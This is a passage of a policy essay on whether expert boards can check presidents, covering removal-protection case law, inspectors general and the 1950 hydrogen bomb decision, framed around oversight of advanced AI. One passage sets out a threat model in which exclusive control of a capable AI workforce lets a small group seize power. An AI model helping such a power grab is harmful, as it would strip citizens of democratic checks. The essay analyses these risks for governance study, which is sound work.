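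A board with security clearances and the power to refuse could fill this gap, and proposals for a board over advanced AI rest on similar reasoning. But the president's constitutional claim is also strongest here. Supporters can narrow the conflict by asking a board to rule only on safety. It might decide whether a plant that handles plutonium is safe to run, and leave the president to decide whether the country needs the plutonium. This division is sensible, but it cannot remove the conflict, because a board that keeps the only plant closed also prevents the weapon from being made.

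### Voters and delay

Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and a statute that binds a president had to pass both houses and was usually signed by an earlier president. Protected experts are therefore less removed from voters than critics say. The overseer theory can also make a president easier to hold to account. Because Jackson accepted that the Treasury Secretary had to give the order, everyone knew whom he had dismissed for refusing. If Jackson had issued the order himself, the Senate would have had less evidence with which to hold him to account.

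The objection is still partly right, because a law passed in 1974 may frustrate a president elected fifty years later on a promise to build reactors, and that president needs Congress's help to change it. After *Slaughter*, though, Congress also faces an obstacle if it wants to take back the commissions' powers. Gorsuch observed that a president can veto any such attempt, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote in each house to succeed.

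The complaint about delay is harder to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit a president's influence by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, but warns that such rules might leave an agency slow or unable to act. A supermajority rule would also have to count empty seats, because a president who is free to dismiss every commissioner from the other party can make a divided board unanimous.

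However, presidential control is not always faster. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, Camacho (2026) reports that the commissioners were ready in May 2025 to publish a draft rule on fusion energy, which the industry had long awaited. The draft went to the White House for review in July and was still there the following February. This suggests that reviewers who answer to the president can also delay urgent work, though one delayed rule does not show that commissions are quick.

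### Evidence that would weaken the case

The argument from conflict of interest would be much weaker if regulators found no more hazards after leaving the agencies that promoted their industries than they had before. The argument for protecting commissioners from removal would also be much weaker if protected commissioners gave way to presidents as often as unprotected officials did.

Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who opposes the current changes at the NRC, told Camacho that they amount to an experiment on whether overregulation has held nuclear power back. If companies build reactors sooner under closer White House control, and inspectors who are free to report what they see find no increase in serious faults, the case for insulating the agency from the president will look weaker.

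The most damaging evidence against this view, for weapons and other secret programmes, would be a case in which experts with a veto would have left the country exposed to a danger the president had correctly foreseen. On the constitutional question, the most damaging evidence would be a record from the ratification debates of 1787 and 1788 showing that voters understood "the executive Power" to include dismissals that Congress could not limit. Sotomayor wrote that the majority had cited no such record.

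## The view that legal independence fails under security pressure and other checks must do the work

Sotomayor and Roberts disagreed about whether Congress may protect a commissioner from the president. Other writers doubt that such protection, even if lawful, would hold against a determined president, especially one who cites national security. Some want Congress to keep more power for itself, and some hope officials inside the executive branch will act as a check. Others would avoid concentrating so much power in one project that a single board has to guard it. These writers disagree about much else, including *Slaughter*.

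Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes this doubt furthest, arguing in *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power* (2026) that no ordinary statute can bind an unscrupulous president in advance. Senator Sam Ervin's 1973 bill to make the Justice Department independent relied on protecting officials from removal, a safeguard the Supreme Court has since all but eliminated. Laws that merely require disclosure, which had looked safer, are vulnerable too. In April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act, which makes presidents' papers public property, unconstitutional in its entirety and advised that the president "need not further comply", although no judge had struck the Act down.

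Eddington concluded that only a constitutional amendment would hold. An amendment is hard to pass because three-quarters of the states must approve it, and the executive's lawyers would still be the first to interpret it.

### Congress and the power it gives away

In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson, who had earlier advised Roosevelt on the helium sale, wrote a concurring opinion best known for sorting presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has said about them. The opinion ends with a warning to Congress.

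Jackson compared how other countries had handled emergencies. Under Germany's Weimar constitution the president could suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement, and governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended for good. In France only parliament could grant emergency powers. Britain's ministers had sweeping powers in both world wars, but Parliament could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

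He did not think judges alone could provide that control. A president also leads a party, and can use its loyalty to win from Congress "what he cannot command under the Constitution". If Congress failed to deal with a crisis, no court ruling would save its authority, because "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

Jackson worried less about powers that Congress grants by statute. In 1939 the Attorney General had counted 99 such grants for war or emergency, and Jackson thought them adequate and reasonably safe, because the public could read their limits. But a president whom the drafters never imagined can invoke a grant that has lain dormant for decades and use it for a purpose they never discussed.

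Justice Gorsuch's worry about the commissions' powers passing to the president rests on a similar point about ordinary regulation. He argued in his *Slaughter* concurrence that before 1935, Congress risked adding to the president's own power by giving an agency broad power. *Humphrey's Executor* made commissions seem like safer recipients, so Congress delegated more freely, and some of the commissions' rules now carry criminal penalties.

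He thought these powers were more dangerous together in the president's hands than any one of them alone. A company that had angered the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but the FTC could then outlaw one of its trade practices, or the securities regulator could create a new crime. Trump had also extended White House review of draft rules to many independent agencies in 2025.

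Gorsuch thought Congress should make the laws itself and delegate only the details. But it is harder for Congress to take power back than to withhold it, because the president can veto the attempt. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect". He therefore looked mainly to the Supreme Court, which could enforce its existing doctrines against open-ended delegation and demand clear statutory authority for extraordinary powers.

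Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch's Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress* (2026) objects that this remedy would move power from one unaccountable place to another, and proposes that Congress rewrite the civil service laws instead. Trump has used a national-security exception in those laws to end collective bargaining at agencies as far from intelligence work as the Food and Drug Administration. Congress could confine the exception to the intelligence agencies. It could also cap jobs without protection from dismissal at 1 per cent of the federal workforce. These changes are sensible, but a president can veto them too.

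Gorsuch's doctrines would also do little to limit weapons programmes. They restrict laws that regulate private conduct, which a president does not need in order to build a bomb in a government laboratory with government staff. Checks that work without the president's signature are more useful here. Gorsuch mentioned Congress's control over spending, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. A weapons programme needs new money, so a president must win votes in both houses to continue it and gains nothing by threatening a veto. Congress may still approve the money, however, because Jackson's point about party loyalty applies fully here.

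### Checks inside the executive

Neal Katyal, a law professor at Georgetown, started by assuming that Congress would not act. In *Internal Separation of Powers*, Katyal (2006) described how a president can read a vague statute broadly, receive deference from the courts, and then use the veto to stop Congress from correcting the reading. He called this "ratchet-and-lock". For example, when three senior Republican senators tried to regulate detention and trials at Guantánamo Bay, the White House threatened to veto any change to the law it was relying on.

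Katyal's second-best solution was to make parts of the executive check one another. He proposed agencies with overlapping jobs, compulsory review by more than one agency, stronger job protection for career officials, reports to Congress, and an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies. He thought the president would get better advice if the State and Defense Departments had to persuade each other. He accepted that presidents could override these checks, but he wanted doing so to be burdensome enough that they would save it for cases they cared about.

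Shirin Sinnar, a law professor at Stanford, examined how well one such check had worked. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can see classified documents, including ones that the government could keep out of a court case as state secrets. Sinnar (2012), in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, studied five of their investigations, which covered:

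- the detention of hundreds of immigrants after the attacks of September 2001
- the FBI's collection of phone and email records
- the CIA's interrogation of terrorist suspects
- the transfer of a Canadian citizen, Maher Arar, to Syria
- the military's monitoring of domestic protests.

The inspector general's investigation of the FBI had the clearest effect. Agents had obtained phone records hundreds of times by sending companies letters that falsely said subpoenas had already been requested and an emergency required the records at once. Outsiders could not sue over the practice because they did not know about it. The FBI used these letters much less once it learned that the inspector general was investigating, and it banned them after the report came out in 2007. It then asserted a new legal basis for asking companies to provide records voluntarily, and Congress did not act on the inspector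 general's request to control its use.

In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reported that interrogators had gone beyond even the permissive legal advice they had received. They had waterboarded one detainee 183 times. The findings reportedly helped persuade the Office of Legal Counsel to withdraw its approval of harsh methods, but the office approved them again under new leadership. In 2007 the CIA opened an investigation of the inspector general, which led to a new "quality control" officer in the inspector general's office.

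Sinnar found that even the strongest inspector general reviews led to no accountability for senior officials and no significant limit on what agencies could legally do, though they were better at exposing misconduct and fixing procedures. She also suspected that inspectors general could criticise so freely partly because they could not enforce their recommendations. If she is right, giving a board the power to stop a programme may make its members more careful about criticising it. Her study covered only five cases, chosen for their importance to individual rights, so it cannot show whether binding power has this effect.

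These watchdogs also depended more on custom than on law. Sinnar (2018), in *Internal Oversight and the Tenuous Protection of Norms*, noted that no statute stopped a new president from dismissing all of them, though none had tried a mass removal since Ronald Reagan in 1981. Trump's transition team asked many to resign in 2017 but backed down after protests. Sinnar worried more about polarisation, because a critical report works by shaming officials, and shame has little force if the president's supporters dismiss every finding as partisan.

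Trump broke the custom on 24 January 2025, when he fired the inspectors general of 18 agencies. Only two cabinet departments, Justice and Homeland Security, kept theirs, according to *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025).

Oversight after the firings was less uniform than they suggest, as Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, shows in *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*. The Pentagon's new inspector general, Platte Moring, froze a staff proposal to examine military targeting in strikes on boats suspected of carrying cocaine because he worried that the review "could become highly political". Yet the acting inspector general before him, a career official, had finished a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal. Goldsmith thought it helped that the leaders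 of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for that report. No comparable request seems to have prompted the boat proposal.

Katyal turned to insiders because Congress had stopped checking the president, but that comparison suggests insiders do best when Congress backs them. In a passage reproduced in *Decaying legal culture in DoD* (2026), Goldsmith complained that courts could not review the Defense Department's lawbreaking and that Congress had been "sadly passive" about it.

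Goldsmith also reported evidence against Eddington's view. A statute can still slow a president down after a dismissal, even if it can't prevent the dismissal. Under a 2022 law, a president who dismisses an inspector general must normally let the deputy take over or choose a senior official already working in an inspector general's office. The Trump administration has mostly complied, so career officials run most of these offices. It has also sent Congress the required explanations, while denying that Congress can limit removals. The main way round the law is to have the Senate confirm a loyalist, and the Senate has confirmed eight nominees, most with ties to the administration.

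### Who holds the information

Congress and inspectors general, like expert boards, depend largely on the people running secret programmes for information about them. The law lets security agencies block some investigations by inspectors general on national-security grounds if they notify Congress. Agencies can also be slow to hand over documents, as Homeland Security was in the Arar case. In March 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reported that the department had denied or revoked its inspector general's access to at least eight databases.

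Leaks can make up for some of this. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, described how a civil liberties board overcame presidential neglect by using the controversy over Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. But a safeguard is unreliable if it works only after an enormous leak.

AI makes secret programmes harder to oversee. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls its use in them a "double black box". The outer box is classification, and the inner one, as Lawfare summarises her argument, is an AI system whose decisions even its creators may not be able to explain. An inspector general with full access might still be unable to explain why a system selected a target. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* notes that Congress already has too few staff to oversee security work well.

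The objection therefore applies to most of the alternatives as well as to boards. A congressional committee still has more leverage than an advisory board, because it can refuse funding until it gets an answer, while the board can only repeat its request.

### Dispersing the power

If several AI projects stayed in separate hands, each board would have less to guard. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright state ownership of AI and "soft" versions of government control, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, or the profit-sharing deals that Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed with developers. Thierer argues that if the government co-owned these systems, officials would choose which firms to support and which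 technical approaches to pursue. He prefers to address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer is mostly concerned with competition and innovation, and does not set out to restrain a president. Researchers who study how AI could help a small group seize power have a more direct reason to favour several projects. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of officials, soldiers and workers, some of whom may refuse. A leader with exclusive control of a large and capable AI workforce might need very few of them, and elections and courts could then formally exist without constraining anybody. If several organisations have comparable systems, no single group gains that advantage, and the others can detect and resist an attempt to seize power.

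Dispersing development among several companies relies less on the government's files than the other checks do, which is its main attraction. But the companies may race one another and cut corners on safety, and each additional site is another place from which a spy could steal a model. Separate ownership also achieves little if the president can give orders to all the companies at once under an emergency statute. Dispersal is a policy for the period before a state project exists, and once the government has built one, somebody still has to oversee it.

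### Where the three views part

People who hold these views differ partly over values, such as how much an election entitles a president to decide. They also make different assumptions about six questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Were the experts whom presidents overrode right? If presidents usually knew something important that the experts did not, the case for presidential authority is much stronger.
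- Do advisers survive giving bad news? If they lose their posts or clearances, their successors will learn to be agreeable, and a president who wants honest advice may not get it.
- Does legal power to decide help? Congress gains little by creating a binding board if presidents get past it as easily as they get past a committee.
- Can emergency law go round the board? A licensing requirement protects nobody if another statute lets officials proceed without a licence.
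- Will courts enforce the board's powers? Those who want to bind the president need judges who will rule against a security claim, and who will do so before the programme is finished.
- Does secrecy disable a board? If members with clearances can find out what they need, a board could work even inside a classified programme. If they see only what the programme's managers choose to show them, its legal powers will matter much less.

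## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

The government declassified almost all of the GAC's report on the hydrogen bomb in 1974, so anyone can compare the advice Truman rejected with what happened afterwards. The scientists had predicted whether the bomb would work and whether the country would be safe without it. Both the United States and the Soviet Union tested such bombs within about six years, which makes this an unusually good case for checking whether overridden experts were right.

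### Who had the power to decide

Under the 1946 Act the GAC could only advise, and the president directed the production of weapons, but the scientists had more influence in practice. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the GAC's advice on technical matters had almost always been "controlling". The AEC's five commissioners, who managed the nuclear programme, ordinarily consulted the Defense Department and then decided whether to develop a new type of weapon.

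This time the commissioners referred the question to Truman. In a memorandum of November 1949, published in the State Department's records as *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949), they explained that the new bomb was so destructive that they felt bound to bring the matter to him, and they accepted that "this decision is one for the President". The GAC's influence had depended on custom inside the AEC, and the committee had no legal power to fall back on once the question reached the White House.

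### The campaign for the Super

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Physicists hoped to use one to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. They called this weapon the Super. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make the explosion bigger, with no theoretical limit. Scientists had worked on the theory for seven years, but it had never been a high priority.

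The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced the test on 23 September, and on 5 October Commissioner Lewis Strauss urged his colleagues to make a "quantum jump" by developing the Super with an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project. He also took the idea to the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, reports that Truman seemed to know nothing about the weapon until then.

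The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for the hydrogen bomb too. They found an ally in Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and feared that the Soviet Union had already given the weapon top priority. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, found their enthusiasm distasteful and called a special meeting of the GAC.

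### The GAC's weekend

The commissioners asked the committee broad questions, such as whether the United States would use a Super if it had one and whether the weapon would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, doubted that anyone could settle such matters in a weekend and suggested a panel to study them for several weeks. Lilienthal prepared a statement proposing the panel, but the committee finished its report by Sunday afternoon.

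Eight of the nine members attended. They heard from the diplomat George Kennan about the Soviet Union, from the physicist Hans Bethe about the bomb's technical problems, and from the AEC's intelligence staff. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that the bomb's main value would be psychological.

The members arrived with different positions. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traced their views over several years and found repeated reversals. Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had endorsed work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and later supported it again. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer still thought it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi thought the country had to explore it, and Isidor Rabi also disagreed with the opponents. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was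 flatly opposed on moral grounds. By Sunday everyone present opposed a crash programme. Lilienthal believed that without Conant the report might have favoured one.

The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the project but could not conclude that the country should reject it. The committee had therefore reached real unanimity only recently, and one forceful member had done much to bring it about.

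### Feasibility, military need and morality

Accounts of the report often run its arguments together, though they deserve different degrees of trust.

The General Advisory Committee had the expertise to judge whether the bomb was feasible. It warned that only a full test would show whether a design worked, and that the programme might need many tests. But it also put the odds of success within five years at "better than even", given an imaginative and concerted effort. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical problems to cover a moral objection. The estimate is strong evidence against that charge, because a committee trying to stop the bomb on technical grounds would be unlikely to have told the government that it would probably work.

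The argument about military need was more mixed. The six members who signed the majority annex argued that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs would provide a "comparably effective" reprisal. The full committee could not tell whether the new weapon would destroy more area per dollar than the old one. Lee DuBridge, a member who was also president of Caltech, worked through the comparison in December:

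- The area that a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area.
- About thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target.
- Each Super would need as much fissionable material as four atomic bombs. It would also need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and producing that would take up reactor time that could otherwise yield material for four more.

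After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed. He conceded that delivering one bomb would be easier than delivering thirty.

The committee still supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, it recommended faster work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and studies of new plants to produce more fissionable material. It also backed the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its power. Conant also wanted larger conventional forces, and worried that the Super would look like an easy substitute for them.

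The committee's moral objection was that nobody could confine so large an explosion to military targets. The majority warned that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi, in a separate annex, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

Scientists have no special authority on that question, which went beyond the GAC's technical remit. Overruling the committee on it does not set aside expertise in the way that overruling it on feasibility would. However, the commissioners had asked whether the country would use the weapon, and the committee could hardly answer without discussing whom the weapon would kill.

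The two annexes also recommended different policies. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the Super without conditions. Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge to do the same, and thought that American instruments would very probably detect any test that broke it. Galison and Bernstein point out that the two groups never addressed this difference. If renunciation was safe whatever the Soviet Union did, as the majority held, it is unclear why Fermi and Rabi made it conditional. The members also did not explain why they had accepted slow research on the weapon since 1947 but now wanted none of that research to lead to a bomb.

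### The replies from the AEC and the military

The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted him to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed or could not be done soon, they wanted him to go ahead with the Super, provided the Defense Department agreed. Dean argued that publicly renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence.

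All five agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop the bomb in about the same time as the United States. They also agreed that, by 1956, the Super might not add much more to American retaliatory power than making more atomic bombs would. In a written exchange, Lewis Strauss pressed Smyth on whether the country could accept being without a weapon that its enemy might have. Smyth replied, "I don't know," and asked whether the country could accept the international situation it was helping to create.

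The Joint Chiefs answered the scientists in two papers. On 23 November they called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb when the United States did not, and claimed this outweighed any moral objection. On 13 January they added that a project to establish whether the bomb was feasible would cost $100 million to $200 million, which the country could afford without disrupting other military programmes. They denied any intention to destroy large cities as an end in itself. They argued that war itself was immoral, so it was "folly" to rank weapons by their immorality.

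McMahon made the moral case for the hydrogen bomb more sharply than the generals did. He asked Truman what the ethical difference was between one Super that would devastate 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that would together devastate the same area. This is a hard question for anyone who accepted the atomic bomb, as the GAC did. DuBridge answered that if the country's moral position was already bad, it had no reason to make it worse.

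### The January announcement and the March order

On 19 November Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him as a committee. Johnson and Lilienthal quarrelled so badly at the first session that Acheson negotiated with each separately, so the committee met only twice. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but did not see how an American example could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm.

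By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' paper made sense to him. Opposition inside the AEC was also weakening. Smyth hinted on 27 January that he might now support the bomb, and Pike was no longer sure what he thought.

The three men brought their recommendation to Truman on 31 January. Lilienthal had signed it reluctantly and began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Bundy notes that Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

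Truman's cautious public statement directed the AEC to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Acheson had wanted to include a passage deferring the decision on production, but he dropped it when Johnson objected.

Truman made the larger commitment in secret, so voters could not hold him to account for it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), the Joint Chiefs asked on 24 February for all-out development and the means to produce and deliver the bombs. Truman approved the request on 10 March, before anyone had shown that a Super could work. In a poll that month, 68 per cent of Americans favoured seeking international control before going ahead and 23 per cent opposed it, although most expected the attempt to fail.

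### What Truman knew and the scientists did not

The files on the January decision give little support to the argument that a president sees more of a problem than any specialist. The scientists had heard from the military and from intelligence officers. The AEC had already answered Truman's question about what the Russians could do in its November memorandum, and the scientists who opposed the bomb had also taken Russian capabilities into account. Some of Truman's diplomatic advisers knew less than the scientists did. Kennan, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, never learned how many atomic bombs the United States had.

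That argument is somewhat stronger for the March order. On 1 February Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Galison and Bernstein think that the Fuchs case and a bleak new study of atomic bombing pushed Truman to speed up the programme. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have revealed much useful information about the Super, because so little was known about it when he left in 1946.

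Truman did understand domestic politics better than the committee. McMahon had told him that a Democratic member of the Joint Committee was threatening to speak out on the floor of Congress unless Truman approved the bomb. Leaks made the secret harder to keep. Senator Edwin Johnson had revealed the project on television in November, as Air Force Magazine (2015) recounts, and newspaper columnists wrote about the secret debate in January. On the morning of the decision, Louis Johnson felt that the "heat was on in the Congress" and that every hour counted. The urgency was political, because the scientists still had no design to build.

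### The design that worked

The GAC was right to doubt the Super as it was then designed. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi, who had returned to Los Alamos to help, calculated that the reaction in Teller's original design would die out. In March 1951 Teller and Ulam found another design, in which a small fission explosion could ignite an almost unlimited amount of fusion fuel.

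Scientists presented the idea in June at a meeting in Oppenheimer's office in Princeton, with several members of the AEC and the GAC present. Everyone there quickly accepted that it was technically sound, and Los Alamos began to plan tests.

The GAC's change of mind suggests that its objection was not purely moral, since the new design would kill just as many people as the old one. But there are other possible explanations. Truman had settled the policy more than a year earlier, so the committee was advising on how to carry it out and could call the design sound without approving of the policy. The Korean War had also begun, and three of the members who had served in 1949 had left.

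The first test, Mike, took place on 1 November 1952, three years after the GAC estimated better than even odds of success within five years. One success can't prove that the odds were right, but the forecast was much better than it would have seemed in 1950, when prospects looked poor.

Teller later wrote that the country could have had the bomb four years sooner if men of Oppenheimer's stature had given the work moral support after Hiroshima. More physicists might have found the flaw in his first design earlier. But Teller and Ulam came up with the idea that replaced it while working on calculations for a 1951 test, and nobody can say when they would have thought of it otherwise. Some scientists blamed part of the delay on Teller's own insistence on an enormous explosion.

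### York's comparison

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the GAC's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. Herbert York was a physicist who later worked for a nuclear test ban under President Jimmy Carter, so he was sympathetic to the committee. His argument depends on the following tests. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons.

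| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Superbomb, too bulky to use as a weapon |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | King | About 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | A few hundred kilotons | Partly fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb that an aircraft could carry |
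| 23 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Superbomb |

York assumed that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs, as the GAC recommended. King or a similar bomb would then have been ready by late 1952. When Joe 4 exploded in August 1953, the Soviet Union would only have caught up with the largest American bomb.

Joe 4 would also have alarmed Washington into a crash programme. If that had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested its own superbomb in April 1956. York thought it could have been quicker, because by 1953 scientists had better computers and results from the booster test. He put the likely date between September 1955 and April 1956.

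He then considered two dates for the Soviet superbomb. In his "worst plausible" world it came in November 1955, as it did in fact, so neither side would have led by more than a few months. A country needs years to turn a first test into a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity and a large supply of atomic bombs. In the world he thought most probable, the Soviet test came in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed, or had its fallout to analyse.

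He concluded that the common belief that a disaster had been averted was "almost surely wrong". Scientific American, which published the article, summed up the committee's opposition as "basically correct".

The worst case is more convincing because it uses the actual Soviet dates. The other case's later date rests on a guess about what Soviet designers learned from Mike, and York wrote only that the fallout "may well" have helped them. Both cases assume that American leaders would have reacted promptly and that Soviet leaders would have gained little from being the only ones with the weapon for a few months.

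### Replies to York

Lewis Strauss thought Truman had acted "in the very nick of time" and that the Soviet Union would never have let the United States catch up. Herman Wolk, a retired Air Force historian, made a similar case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009), noting that the Soviet Union announced a thermonuclear explosion only nine months after Mike.

The disagreement depends largely on how Joe 4 is classified. If it was a true hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was less than a year behind, and an American pause might have given it the lead. York classed it as a large atomic bomb with some fusion fuel, with at most a tenth of Mike's yield and probably less than King's. By that classification, the gap was three years. The yields support York, since the Soviet Union did not test a weapon in the megaton range until 1955.

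The evidence that the Soviet programme would have gone ahead whatever the United States did is much stronger. York accepted that both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation. Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer telling him over lunch that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if the United States did, and otherwise would not. If Oppenheimer believed that, he was very probably wrong. Bundy observed that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for hoping that the Soviet Union would follow an American example of restraint.

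But the committee's majority wrote that the Russians might succeed in making the weapon and argued that atomic bombs would still deter them, so its view of the country's safety did not depend on Soviet restraint. The Soviet decision to go ahead weakens the case for renouncing the weapon as a gesture, but does little to weaken York's argument about safety.

Bundy found York "persuasive technically, but not politically", because in his view no president could have survived the discovery that the Soviet Union had broken through while the United States held back. He thought Truman made the right decision, given the choice his advisers presented. The political risk is a good reason for a president to overrule a committee, but Truman gave a different one. He told the public that he was acting to make sure the country could defend itself, and York's comparison suggests that it could have done so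 whichever way he decided.

On the evidence, the scientists were right about feasibility and probably right that the United States could safely wait. They were too hopeful that other countries would follow an American example of restraint. Test results cannot settle the moral question.

### What the process lacked

Bundy was less troubled by Truman's choice than by the options that never reached him. Fermi and Rabi had written down the main parts of what was later called a test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union would each promise not to test a hydrogen bomb, and each could check on the other without inspectors on its territory, using the kind of instruments that had detected the Soviet atomic test. Neither country could be sure it had a working weapon without testing it. Theoretical research could have continued, which would have protected the United States if the talks failed.

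There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, or that Acheson ever studied it. Bundy gave several explanations:

- Secrecy kept informed people out of the argument. Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the weapon in public, and the GAC's members obeyed while supporters of the bomb lobbied privately. Rabi later regretted that the committee had simply gone home.
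- The staff work was narrow. Truman's naval aide had suggested a working group that included Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant, but the officials who did the work mostly defended the positions of their own departments.
- The two sides had come to see each other as enemies. Bundy suspected that Oppenheimer's disgust at the lobbying drove him to oppose all development, when he might have looked for a compromise.
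- Truman left the inquiry to others. Bundy thought that a president dealing with nuclear weapons has a duty "to understand for himself".

The committee shares some of the blame. It had a weekend to consider a question that Wilson thought needed weeks, and it submitted two annexes without explaining which was better. A president who read only that the scientists opposed the bomb could easily have missed that two of them were proposing a bargain.

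A better process would probably not have stopped the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein judge that Truman's decision was "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his trust in Acheson and his fear of Congress. Stalin might well have refused a test ban, and Bundy did not claim that he would have accepted one. However, the United States would have given up little by offering one. It had no workable design until March 1951 and no device to test until November 1952, so it could have negotiated for more than two years while its theorists kept working. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen the government's wartime research, privately urged Acheson to seek an agreement before the first test. By then the programme had too much momentum, and nobody put the idea to Truman.

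It is also doubtful that a legal veto would have let the GAC prevail. McMahon and most of his committee wanted the bomb, and in a poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement, 73 per cent of the public supported him, so Congress would probably have changed the law. Truman could also have waited for vacancies on the GAC. The terms of Fermi, Hartley Rowe and Seaborg ended in 1950, and one of the new members was Willard Libby, a chemist who had backed the Super from the start. But either course would have taken months, and a vote in Congress would have forced the public debate Truman was trying to avoid.

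## What happened to advisers who gave unwelcome advice

The GAC kept meeting after Truman rejected its advice on the hydrogen bomb, but four years later the government cut off its former chairman's access to classified information. Presidents and their officials have since closed several other advisory bodies or removed their members, and some of these bodies had criticised a favoured programme. The criticism was not necessarily the reason, since officials may have wanted to save money, or a new agency head may have wanted different people. The best evidence of motive is what officials wrote at the time, whether they spared others who had given the same advice, and whether they also closed bodies that had given no unwelcome advice.

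### Oppenheimer's clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer left the GAC in 1952 but remained an AEC consultant, with a clearance due to expire on 30 June 1954. In November 1953 William Borden, who had run the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy under McMahon, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to deny Oppenheimer access to secret information, and the AEC suspended his clearance in December. The AEC's chairman by then was Lewis Strauss, who had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb inside the commission.

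The AEC's charges against Oppenheimer mostly concerned his Communist friends and relatives, but they also included opposing the hydrogen bomb after Truman had approved it and discouraging other scientists from working on it. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason. The commissioners upheld the result four to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have lapsed anyway. They cited his character and associations, and did not rely on his views about the bomb.

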